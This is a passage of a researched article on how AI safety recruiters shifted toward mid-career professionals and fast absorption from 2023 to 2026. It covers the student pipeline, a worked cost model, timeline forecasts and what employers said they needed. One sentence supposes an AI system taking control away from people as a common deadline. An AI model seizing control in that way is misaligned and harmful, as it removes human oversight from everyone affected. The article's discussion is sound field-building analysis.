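# The turn to mid-career recruitment and fast absorption in AI safety, 2023 to 2025

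## What was the student pipeline, and what changed from 2023?

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work that aims to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Until about 2022, people usually entered the field through the student pipeline. They came across the subject at university, read about it in a discussion group, went on to graduate study or a fellowship, and took a first job some years later. Between 2023 and 2025, several organisations that recruit for the field began to put more effort into mid-career professionals, who have substantial experience in another line of work, and into fast absorption, which means getting a newcomer from first contact to useful work in months. The reason they gave most often was that very capable AI might arrive before a student could finish training.

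Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A "timeline" is a forecast of when either will arrive, and a short timeline puts the date within roughly five years. Field-building is the work of bringing people, money and organisations into a field, rather than doing its research or policy work. Generalists, who work in management, operations, communications or programmes rather than research, do much of it. Field-builders judge a programme by its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A course whose graduates all find jobs has a small counterfactual effect if most of them would have found those jobs anyway.

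Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers, so the size of the field can only be estimated. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones, when the commonly accepted figure was around 100 in all. In December 2022, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, raised its own estimate from 300 to 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. It took the geometric mean of three separate estimates, as described in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* One of the three was adapted from McAleese's count, so the agreement between the two totals is weaker evidence than it appears.

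By 2025 the field had more than a thousand people, up from a few dozen in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which relies partly on a later count by McAleese. The total depends on a judgement about who belongs in it. Using a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. On any of these figures, the field in 2022 was small enough that a few dozen experienced hires would have made a visible difference.

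A few organisations come up repeatedly. 80,000 Hours runs a website, a podcast and a job board, and holds about 1,400 advice calls a year. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the field's largest funder. MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor, started as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Kairos, which grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, now handles most of the support for university AI safety groups, according to *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline*.

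### The route through university

The student pipeline usually began with a university group. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, had chapters at many universities, some of which took up AI safety or led to separate AI safety groups. These groups mainly offered reading courses. The best known was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which the effective altruism group in Cambridge ran online from a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. One round in 2021 had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, according to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). The format is still in use at MIT AI Alignment, whose *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) curriculum covers eight weeks, with one meeting a week in small sections and no work in between.

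A student who wanted to go further then needed supervision, which was always scarce. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes an early attempt to spread it across more students. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took on 14 people from the reading course. They worked through shared readings for a few months, summarised and extended an existing piece of research, and then attempted an open problem. Hubinger gave each person half an hour a week in the first stage, then halved the group and gave each person an hour a week in the second. Each stage took seven hours a week of his time, even though a Stanford initiative handled the interviews and logistics.

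The slower option was a doctorate, which commonly takes four to six years. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* said that readers who could get into one of the ten best PhD programmes in machine learning would be on track to lead research.

The best evidence on how long the student pipeline took covers only its early part. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing, or interested in, work to improve the long-term future, a category that includes AI safety. Their median age when they first met effective altruism or neighbouring ideas was 20, and 27% had met them by 18. The median year of first contact was 2015, and advisers had picked the respondents from people who came to their notice from 2017 onwards, so Open Philanthropy put the typical lag between first contact and notice at two to four years. The sample includes only people whom advisers found promising, so it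 misses those who drifted away and those who had not yet come to advisers' notice.

The student picture also fits this group better than it fits effective altruism as a whole. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that the median age at first involvement in effective altruism was 24, a little older than the typical undergraduate, and the age seemed to be rising with each cohort. Part of the gap is probably because the survey asked when people first got involved, and people tend to hear about a movement before then.

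Estimates for the later stages are mostly guesswork. The most explicit is a worked example by Chris Leong, who was then recruiting for the field. In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Leong (2022) imagined a new local group whose organisers take two years to develop a solid set of programmes and two more to scale them up, then run the group for five. Members need five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing effective research, which brings the total to nineteen years.

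Nine of those years are spent building and running the group, and the benefits come in the last five. The total therefore overstates the delay for a student who joins an existing group, which is just the five years of training. Combined with the survey, this means that someone who first heard of the subject at 20 would be doing useful research between about 25 and 29, depending on how much the training overlaps with the period the survey measured. But five years is also the upper limit of a short timeline, which is why the figure has been so influential.

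### Why recruiters went after students

Leong gave two reasons: junior people have far more time to engage, and young people tend to be more open to new ideas. The first reason still holds. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 map of the field, also contrasts students, who have plenty of time for talks and videos about AI risk, with mid-career professionals, who get fewer chances to think about it.

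Organisers also focused on students because they were easier to reach and were still choosing a career. An organiser can reach most of a computer science department with one message to a mailing list and a room with free food, and there is no equivalent for engineers scattered across a hundred companies. Encouragement at 20 may change which internship someone applies for, while acting on it at 40 means giving up a salary and perhaps some seniority. The drawback is that students lack skills that take years of practice. The 2026 map lists communications, information security and complex management among these. It describes the opposite gap in experienced people, who have the skills but lack context on AI safety.

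### Experienced recruits before 2023

The idea of recruiting people from other careers into AI safety predates 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant to MIRI for an "AI safety retraining project", which would give stipends, structure and guidance to computer programmers and other technically proficient people who were considering a career change. Good Ventures, the foundation that funded the grant, dates the award to June 2018 on its web page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The stipends would now be called career-transition grants, which cover an individual's living and training expenses during a move into AI safety work. MIRI expected each transition to take three to six months, so at an assumed $5,000 a month each, the grant would have supported five to ten people. The page describes a plan, so it is not evidence that the project worked.

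In the same year, 80,000 Hours started a headhunting service that drew up lists of candidates for hiring managers. It paused the service in January 2021 because early data suggested that advice calls were more cost-effective and because it thought it had too many programmes for the size of its team.

Even the reading course was never only for students. Before a round in early 2023, its organisers wrote in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment* that they were most excited about applicants who were professional software engineers or students of technical subjects. The team behind the course had by then founded BlueDot Impact, and said that many people already had the skills to contribute but wanted support to take the "career-switching leap". 80,000 Hours pointed some readers towards a PhD, but in the same guide it told strong software engineers that they could apply for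 certain research jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning.

### The 2022 argument about a time crunch

People in the field were also arguing openly about timing. In a June 2022 post, Leong used the nineteen-year example to argue that if recruits take years to mature, the urgent period for recruiting comes well before the urgent period for research, and might already have begun. Leong conceded that outreach could aim at established researchers instead, but thought this would be harder, and advised would-be organisers to start sooner.

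Several replies drew different conclusions from the same premise. Thomas Woodside thought that short timelines would mean the crunch had already passed. If AGI was five years away, Woodside expected recruiting among undergraduates "to not matter at all"; if it was ten years away, one might say such recruiting was nearly over. Woodside added that talking to technology executives, policymakers and existing machine-learning researchers "would have a different timeline", which anticipated much of what happened from 2023. Aaron Scher agreed, and suggested that outreach to researchers at graduate level and above could still be useful in the last five years before AGI.

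Abby Hoskin asked whether anyone worried about short timelines shouldn't quit recruiting and work on alignment directly. Leong replied that being worried was different from being confident, and put the chance of short timelines at 25 to 70%. Leong also thought that humanity's chance of survival might come mostly from futures where AI takes longer to arrive. This second point is the stronger argument for recruiting students, because a recruiter who accepts it should put more effort into the futures where it can still change the outcome, and those futures may leave time for a long training.

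A commenter named Justis disputed the five-year figure, suggesting that many of the leading safety researchers had been good almost from the start or after a year or so of preparation. If that is typical, the student pipeline was faster than in the worked example, and the case for bypassing it is weaker. Justis said this was only an impression, and Leong had called the example hypothetical, so there was little evidence on the central question of how long a newcomer takes to become useful.

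### What changed, and when

- 2023: 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service, a step that 80,000 Hours (2023) had listed in March among its experiments for the year. In a later review, 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that it knew more candidates than before, that there were more jobs to fill, and that transformative AI seemed likelier to come soon, which made programmes with an early payoff more attractive.
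- December 2023: Open Philanthropy opened its "early-career funding program" to later-career people and renamed it to match. It announced the change in Open Philanthropy's *Updates to Open Phil's career development and transition funding program*.
- November 2024: BlueDot Impact advertised a free online course that took five days, at three hours a day, in BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* (2024). It ran from 2 to 6 December.
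- March 2025: 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, which it thought companies might plausibly build by 2030. The plan included more headhunting and direct approaches to promising people.

Of these events, the headhunting decision is the clearest evidence of the turn, because 80,000 Hours explicitly tied it to timelines. The funding change is weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of graduate study had not changed, that it expected such study to remain a large fraction of the grants, and that the new wording partly described what it was already doing. Its examples of people it might fund ranged from a final-year undergraduate considering a PhD to a professor on sabbatical, and it did not say how many years into a career counts as "later". BlueDot Impact offered its five-day course to capable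 people in general, so it gave students a shorter way into the field too.

The "turn" to mid-career recruitment was therefore a change of emphasis, and its size has to be checked programme by programme. More opportunities for experienced people did not necessarily mean fewer opportunities for students. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, expected about 2,000 people to train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is several times the number of people the whole field employed in 2022, by McAleese's count.

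## Why would short timelines favour experienced recruits?

The people who replied to Leong in 2022 had already sketched most of the argument that recruiters later relied on. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Human work on AI safety has a deadline, after which it can do little to change the outcome.
2. Training delays a newcomer's first useful work, and the delay uses up time before the deadline.
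3. People with experience in a related job need less training than students.
4. A recruiter therefore gets more useful work before the deadline from an experienced person than from a student, if the two are alike in other respects.

They are rarely alike in other respects, so the conclusion needs some arithmetic. The premises also need care.

The deadline depends on the job. For a technical researcher, it comes when AI systems can do the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a milestone of this kind, the "superhuman AI researcher", in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Even then, people working alongside the AIs might still add something, so the deadline is not strict. A civil servant who drafts rules for AI companies may have more time than a researcher,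 or less if governments settle the important questions early. If an AI system took control away from people altogether, everyone would have the same deadline.

The length of training is still mostly a guess, and the advantage of experience depends on how relevant it is. A machine-learning engineer who moves into safety research can still use most of their skills, but a barrister would start close to where an undergraduate does and would lose less time by going into policy.

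### A worked example

A simple formula puts these considerations together:

value per unit of cost = chance of being hired × yearly output × expected useful years ÷ cost of recruitment

A person's useful years are the years between the end of their training and the deadline, or zero if the deadline comes first. The expected number is the average over all possible deadlines, weighted by the probability of each.

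Suppose a student takes four years to be ready and an experienced recruit takes one, and the deadline falls in either year 3 or year 10. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Student | Experienced recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Useful years if the deadline is year 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Useful years if the deadline is year 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Expected useful years at even odds | 3.0 | 5.5 |

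If everything else is equal, including cost, the experienced recruit is ahead of the student unless the deadline is very distant or there is none. This holds whatever the odds of the earlier deadline, because the recruit gets three more years of work even if the later one is certain. If the student is 22, the recruit is 40 and both retire at 65, the recruit has at most 24 useful years and the student has 39, so the student does better only if the deadline is more than 28 years away.

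Short timelines start to matter when experienced people cost more to recruit, as they probably do, given their salaries and how scattered they are. Suppose an experienced recruit costs twice as much as a student. If the early deadline has a 50% chance, the student is now slightly better value, at 3.0 useful years per unit of cost against 2.75 for the experienced recruit. The two tie at a 60% chance, and above that the experienced recruit is better value.

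That 60% moves a long way when the other inputs change:

| Experienced recruit costs twice as much, and... | Chance of the early deadline at which the two tie |
|---|---|
| nothing else differs | 60% |
| has half the student's chance of being hired | 88% |
| produces 1.5 times as much per year | no tie: experienced recruit always ahead |
| the student's output grows 20% a year once ready | 84% |
| both people's output grows 20% a year once ready | no tie: experienced recruit always ahead |

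If an experienced recruit costs three times as much as a student and nothing else changes, the tie moves to 82%. The chance of being hired matters exactly as much as cost, so a recruit who costs twice as much but is twice as likely to get a job is no more expensive per hire. People enthusiastic about experienced recruits can most easily overlook this input, because somebody with fifteen years in another industry may be ready quickly and still not find an employer.

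The case for students often rests on the view that a young researcher's output will grow until they are much better than an experienced recruit. In the table's fourth row, the student produces about two and a half times their starting output by the sixth year, while the experienced recruit never improves. That assumption is generous to the student, who benefits from the difference in growth. If both improve at the same rate, the gains go mostly to whoever started first.

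In this model, shorter timelines favour experienced recruits only while the deadline leaves them enough time to do useful work. If the early deadline moves from year 3 to year 1, neither the experienced recruit nor the student does any useful work before it. The comparison then depends entirely on the later deadline, which gives the experienced recruit 9 useful years and the student 6. If the experienced recruit costs twice as much, the student is the better buy unless the early deadline is certain. Only recruits who need no training can help before a deadline that close, so anyone choosing between the other two should plan for a late one.

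So far a year of work has counted the same in every scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates the probability of each timeline from its "leverage", a strategy's expected impact if that timeline comes true. It argues that leverage is not obviously higher when time is short, though some people assume it is because fewer people are working on the problem and each counts for more. In the example, if a year of work is worth twice as much under the early deadline, the break-even probability of that deadline falls from 60% to 43%. If a year is worth twice as much under the late deadline, it rises to 75%. Two recruiters who agree on every date and cost could still recruit different people because they disagree about leverage.

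### The advice to university groups in 2025

The deadline argument was most awkward for university groups, because they were the start of the student pipeline. In January 2025 some of their organisers met for a three-day workshop in Berkeley, and one participant wrote up the resulting advice. The write-up assumed that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete once AI could automate 99% of the jobs that can be done entirely remotely. It concluded that field-building had a deadline, and advised groups to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two to three years.

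The practical recommendations followed from that cut-off. Groups should contact professors and graduate students in relevant areas, run selective training for highly skilled people, and prefer small gatherings to large events. Organisers already doing valuable research should not give it up to run a group. Students with technical skills who could not contribute to technical work within three years might go into AI governance, which has less background to learn. This last suggestion keeps students in the field by shortening their training, so it doesn't depend on recruiting older people.

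The write-up quoted a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who gave a 19% chance to 2025, 19% to 2026, 12% to 2027 and 6% each to 2028 and 2029. On those figures, someone who started in January 2025 and needed one year of training had an 81% chance of being ready in time. The chance fell to 62% with two years of training, 50% with three and 44% with four. Most of the drop comes from the first two years, and going from three years to four lowers the chance by only six points. The forecast is therefore a good reason to look for people who can start almost at once, but a much weaker reason for setting a cutoff at three years.

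People disagreed even about whom a short deadline would favour. According to one reply to the advice, people without much experience in AI safety had often produced some of its best work, so undergraduates would often look better than graduate students over a two-year window. University groups also had a record of influencing careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, reports a 2023 survey in which 25% of 329 people named a university group among their four main influences. But those people had years to develop, and new recruits may not have that long if timelines are short.

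The participant who wrote up the advice also hedged, saying that groups should document their work and prepare successors, partly because new students arrive every year and partly because timelines might be longer than expected.

### How forecasts moved between 2023 and 2026

Whether the advice was right depended on forecasts that kept changing. In November 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of 13 years until 99% of remote jobs were automated, or about 2036. Kokotajlo's median had for some years been 2027. Cotra's forecast left recruiters plenty of time to train a student, but Kokotajlo's left almost none.

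Forecast timelines shortened after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in late 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. In January 2025 Cotra wrote that progress on tasks that take human experts several hours had been almost twice as fast as she expected. In April Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland's own median forecast for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2031, later than in the scenario.

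The forecasts then lengthened. Lifland's median moved to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November it was 2035. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which Kokotajlo and Lifland's group released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted.

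Timelines had shortened again by April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. The forecasts changed partly because the length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling faster than the two forecasters had thought, and partly because Kokotajlo had lowered his requirements for an automated coder after being impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

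In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) illustrates it with a simple version that subtracts one from the speed-up and assumes the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x when coding is fully automated. The remainder would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028. With the 3.6-month doubling time implied by surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives roughly November 2027. The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias would affect the doubling time less than the estimated speed-up itself.

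The three forecasters combined this with other methods and came out far apart:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A student who began a four-year training that month had less than a one-in-ten chance of finishing before the automated coding milestone under Kokotajlo's forecast, and a little under one in two under Lifland's. An experienced recruit who needed a year had better than even odds under both. Automated coding is a strict deadline, since plenty of safety work would remain after it. Even so, two colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence would give a student quite different advice.

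The size of the swings in timeline forecasts is also a problem for recruiters. During 2025 and 2026, individual forecasters' medians moved by two to four years and then back by a similar amount, and the training that these forecasts were supposed to guide takes about as long. A recruiter who stopped recruiting students in early 2025, resumed that winter and stopped again in the spring would have changed course twice before a single cohort finished.

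### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The largest single change came in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, in which Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, the group also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

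Their main reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4%.

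Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecast that depends heavily on the report has both problems.

OpenAI then published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of its training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

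One explanation is that AI is speeding up the research, and another is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that account, the steep section of the curve reflects a backlog of research and may not continue. This is a serious alternative because it fits the date of the bend without assuming that AI sped up the research.

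Loss also misses a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Reasoning models, which did much to shorten forecasts, arrived during those years, so loss alone is a poor guide to the deadline. Mowshowitz still thought the new figures should raise confidence that progress was accelerating. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December, which also falls over time, and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Testing those abilities is also difficult, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities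 most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

OpenAI had published its curve to support a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies agree on limits none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The forecasts for 2027 assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the companies do slow down, people in training will have more time.

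Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. For example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's report is more direct evidence of how fast research is moving inside a leading company, though outsiders can see less of it.

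If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the worked example would have two deadlines instead of one. The deadline for technical research might still be close, but the deadline for reforming regulators, or for preparing hospitals and courts, would be much further off, and a student would have time to train for that work. Experienced people would still be valuable for it because they know how such institutions operate, but no longer because they could start sooner.

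In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI and said he could not rule it out within nine months. Because of this uncertainty, he thinks governments should hedge against an early arrival while also building institutions and movements that may need many years. He applied the same thinking to the mix of work across the field in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. A field with hundreds of recruits can have some people doing doctorates and others in jobs, even though each person must choose between them.

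The November forecasts weaken the case for experienced recruits who need time to retrain. Someone who begins a one-year transition in December 2026 will be ready in December 2027, by which time the AI Futures Project thinks the superhuman researcher will probably exist. For technical research, that is close to the year-1 case in the worked example, where experience stops being an advantage under the early deadline. The reasoning that favoured a 40-year-old engineer over a student in 2024 now favours an engineer who could start immediately over one who needs a year. 80,000 Hours had a later date in mind, 2030, when it changed its strategy in 2025.

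### Reasons that do not depend on timelines

Some of the reasons to recruit experienced people would still hold if everyone became confident that AGI was thirty years away. Most obviously, jobs such as management and information security take years of practice, which is partly why employers ask for experience.

Another such reason, and perhaps the strongest, is supervision, which is always scarce in the student pipeline. An experienced researcher who becomes a mentor can train students who would otherwise have nobody to learn from. In the worked example, the two kinds of recruit compete for the same money, but a senior person who supervises five juniors each year raises the value of all of them. This matters more if timelines are long, because the students have longer to use what they learned.

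Experienced people may also bring contacts and a reputation that a recent graduate can't acquire quickly. A former official knows which colleague to call about a draft regulation, and a well-known professor can make a research topic respectable in a department. Only some experienced recruits have these advantages, since ten years of writing software for a bank, for example, would not provide them.

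Another reason to want research early has nothing to do with AGI. Research topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so a person who joins when there are three researchers can influence a topic's direction far more than one who joins when there are three hundred. For this reason, some cost-effectiveness models of field-building have discounted research by 20% for each year of delay. At that rate, a year of research now is worth about six years done eight years from now, which is roughly when a current undergraduate would finish a doctorate.

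The size of the discount is a judgement, and even its direction is disputable. Some safety research may be more useful later, when there are more advanced models to study. If research became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, a year of research today would be worth less than a quarter as much as a year of research eight years from now, which would justify waiting for a recruit to finish a doctorate.

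## What did employers say they needed?

In the worked example, a recruit's chance of getting a job matters exactly as much as the cost of finding them, and employers determine that chance. Between 2024 and 2026, several organisations asked employers what they were looking for. Most of the answers involved experience, but that can mean a good record in any demanding job, years in a particular profession, or years in AI safety itself. Recruiting bankers and barristers would do little to relieve a shortage of people with years in AI safety quickly.

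### What MATS heard in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each. It wanted to know whom to admit to its own fellowship and how to train them. The interviews were anonymous, and MATS published what it took to be the consensus, without counting how many people held each view. It sorted researchers into three types:

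- Connectors come up with new research directions and link theory to experiments. They often need a long time before they produce anything useful.
- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and run the next ones. At first they mostly work on somebody else's research agenda.
- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but are at their best when managing people and projects or communicating.

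Demand depended on the employer:

| Employer | Most wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Experienced iterators | A long backlog of experiments |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators with some experience | The founder is usually a connector and already has the ideas |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then iterators | Growth creates management work |
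| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | They preferred proposals within a few established directions |
| University labs | Iterators, with more interest in connectors than elsewhere | They value links to older research on AI |

MATS left governance organisations out of the analysis because it had too little data on them.

These answers supported recruiting from other careers. Nearly all iterators had first proved themselves in another field, often engineering, although MATS thought new iterators might still need six months or more of training. Amplifiers learn most of their skills in ordinary jobs, and organisations often successfully hired people with little background in AI safety for these roles. Few employers wanted more connectors, the only type that was nearly impossible to find outside the field, because people learn to reason about AI safety best by spending a lot of time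 doing it.

Amplifiers were plentiful in the wider economy, yet growing organisations were short of them. MATS suggested either more outreach to professionals or more management training for people who already cared about AI safety. The shortage is equally consistent with both remedies, but only outreach involves recruiting from other careers.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for AI companies, saying managers were the team's most important hires. MATS replied that one manager makes room for five to ten iterators. An employer can therefore want a manager most and still have many more vacancies for iterators, so the number of vacancies is a poor guide to the value of filling one. Another reader said that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking companies how many chief executives they want. Such a survey would mostly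 miss the people who would start new organisations.

### Scarce supervisors and better AI tools

MATS Research updated the study in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main finding was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organisation with few seniors can't train many newcomers, even if it can afford to pay them. It therefore hires people who need little supervision.

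Such an organisation also can't tolerate many hiring mistakes. It trusts candidates most when someone on the staff, or a colleague whose judgement the staff know, has worked with them. Fellowships matter so much for hiring partly because they let a mentor watch somebody work for months. An engineer with fifteen years at a bank is at a disadvantage because the employer doesn't know any of their referees.

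The interviewees also thought AI was raising the standard people had to meet. They thought experienced engineers could see when AI-written code was badly designed and correct it, while junior engineers tended to accept it and build software that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations therefore expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to build or study. This is a reasonable account of how AI tools might favour experience, but it rests on managers' impressions of their own teams. It also assumes that judgement will be slower to automate than execution. If the AI Futures Project is right to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, senior people may not keep their advantage for long.

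Demand was still strongest for iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. This may be the most important finding in either study for mid-career recruitment, because it would shift demand from the researchers who are easiest to bring in from other fields to those who are hardest. Someone who spends 2026 retraining as an iterator could finish just as employers start looking for connectors instead.

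The leading AI companies needed senior software engineers to put safety techniques into products without making the products worse at other things. They mostly filled these roles with engineers they already employed, who knew the internal systems, even though mid-career recruits seemed well suited to work that people usually learn over years in industry. In governance, candidates with strong technical skills often did not understand how government works, and employers wanted people who had worked in it.

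Teichman described the study as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews on governance than on technical work. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, he said nobody had formally checked, but he thought the three types still fitted and the emphasis was shifting. The finding that employers had little room for junior researchers is more credible because MATS mostly trains such researchers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. MATS's recommendation that fellows leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor is more in its own interest.

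### How much experience is enough?

BlueDot also spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, and heard much the same thing. They wanted people who could "own and lead work independently" and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. A policy lead, for example, would have worked directly with government and have a record of turning technical research into usable briefings. An engineer would be able to build a working system from a vague requirement and help a junior colleague fix a difficult bug.

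The managers did not insist on years of experience in AI safety, partly because few people have it. They would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere from someone who had engaged seriously with the field. This is the clearest support from employers for recruiting from other professions, but it isn't quite a preference for older people, since a few impressive projects could count as a strong record. BlueDot also wrote that the biggest barrier for capable people was a lack of context, and recommended its own free 30-hour course. It gave no figures to support this, and it has an interest in people taking the course.

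A larger survey from the same period, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), suggests a lower bar. Several of its 38 respondents, all of whom ran AI safety organisations, said that one to three years building a relevant skill, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. One to three years was also "plenty" for policy. Employers found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, along with Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI, two profiles that don't depend on seniority.

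A person with two years of experience is closer to a recent graduate than to a mid-career professional. On this evidence, the student pipeline needed to add a couple of years in an ordinary job rather than be replaced. But 80,000 Hours wrote up the results in a newsletter for job hunters, told them they did not need ten years of experience, and did not report how many respondents held each view. If it wanted more people to apply, it had a reason to pick the encouraging answers. Technical research, which employs much of the field, was an explicit exception.

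### What the job advertisements show

Job advertisements are a useful check on interviews because an employer has to commit to some description of the job. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies open on 17 June 2026 at eight organisations. About 6% (roughly four jobs) were open to early-career applicants, and 46% (roughly 32 jobs) had an explicitly senior title.

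The count depends on keywords. According to its *Method & limitations* (2026), a program put a job in the senior group if its title contained a word such as "senior", "head", "lead", "manager" or "founding". It counted a job as open to early-career applicants if the title had a word like "junior" or "fellow", or if the description asked for no more than two years' experience. About half of the advertisements fell into neither group. A "Research Engineer" job with no stated minimum experience might well go to a strong graduate, so 6% is closer to a lower limit on the early-career share than an estimate of it. The keyword "manager" may also put some junior jobs in the senior group, since programme managers can be quite junior.

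Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years, and the median was four. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) classed one to four years as junior and five to nine as mid-career. Those two bands made up most of the AI jobs on its board in 2023 and 2024, with fewer for complete beginners or senior people. The board's monthly average rose from 63 AI jobs to 105 over those two years. Both sources suggest that employers often wanted people with a few years of experience, but neither shows that the typical vacancy called for someone as old as 40.

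The 2026 count also has a narrow sample. The *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research supplied 51 of the 69 jobs. GovAI and Redwood Research are missing because a program could not read their job pages. The count also leaves out MATS and the other big fellowships, through which most juniors enter the field. It covers only one day's vacancies, so it isn't evidence that demand for juniors fell between 2023 and 2026.

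Unadvertised jobs bias the figures the other way. 80,000 Hours often heard from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience but might never post the job. If so, a senior person will learn more from a headhunter than from a job board.

### Different shortages in different jobs

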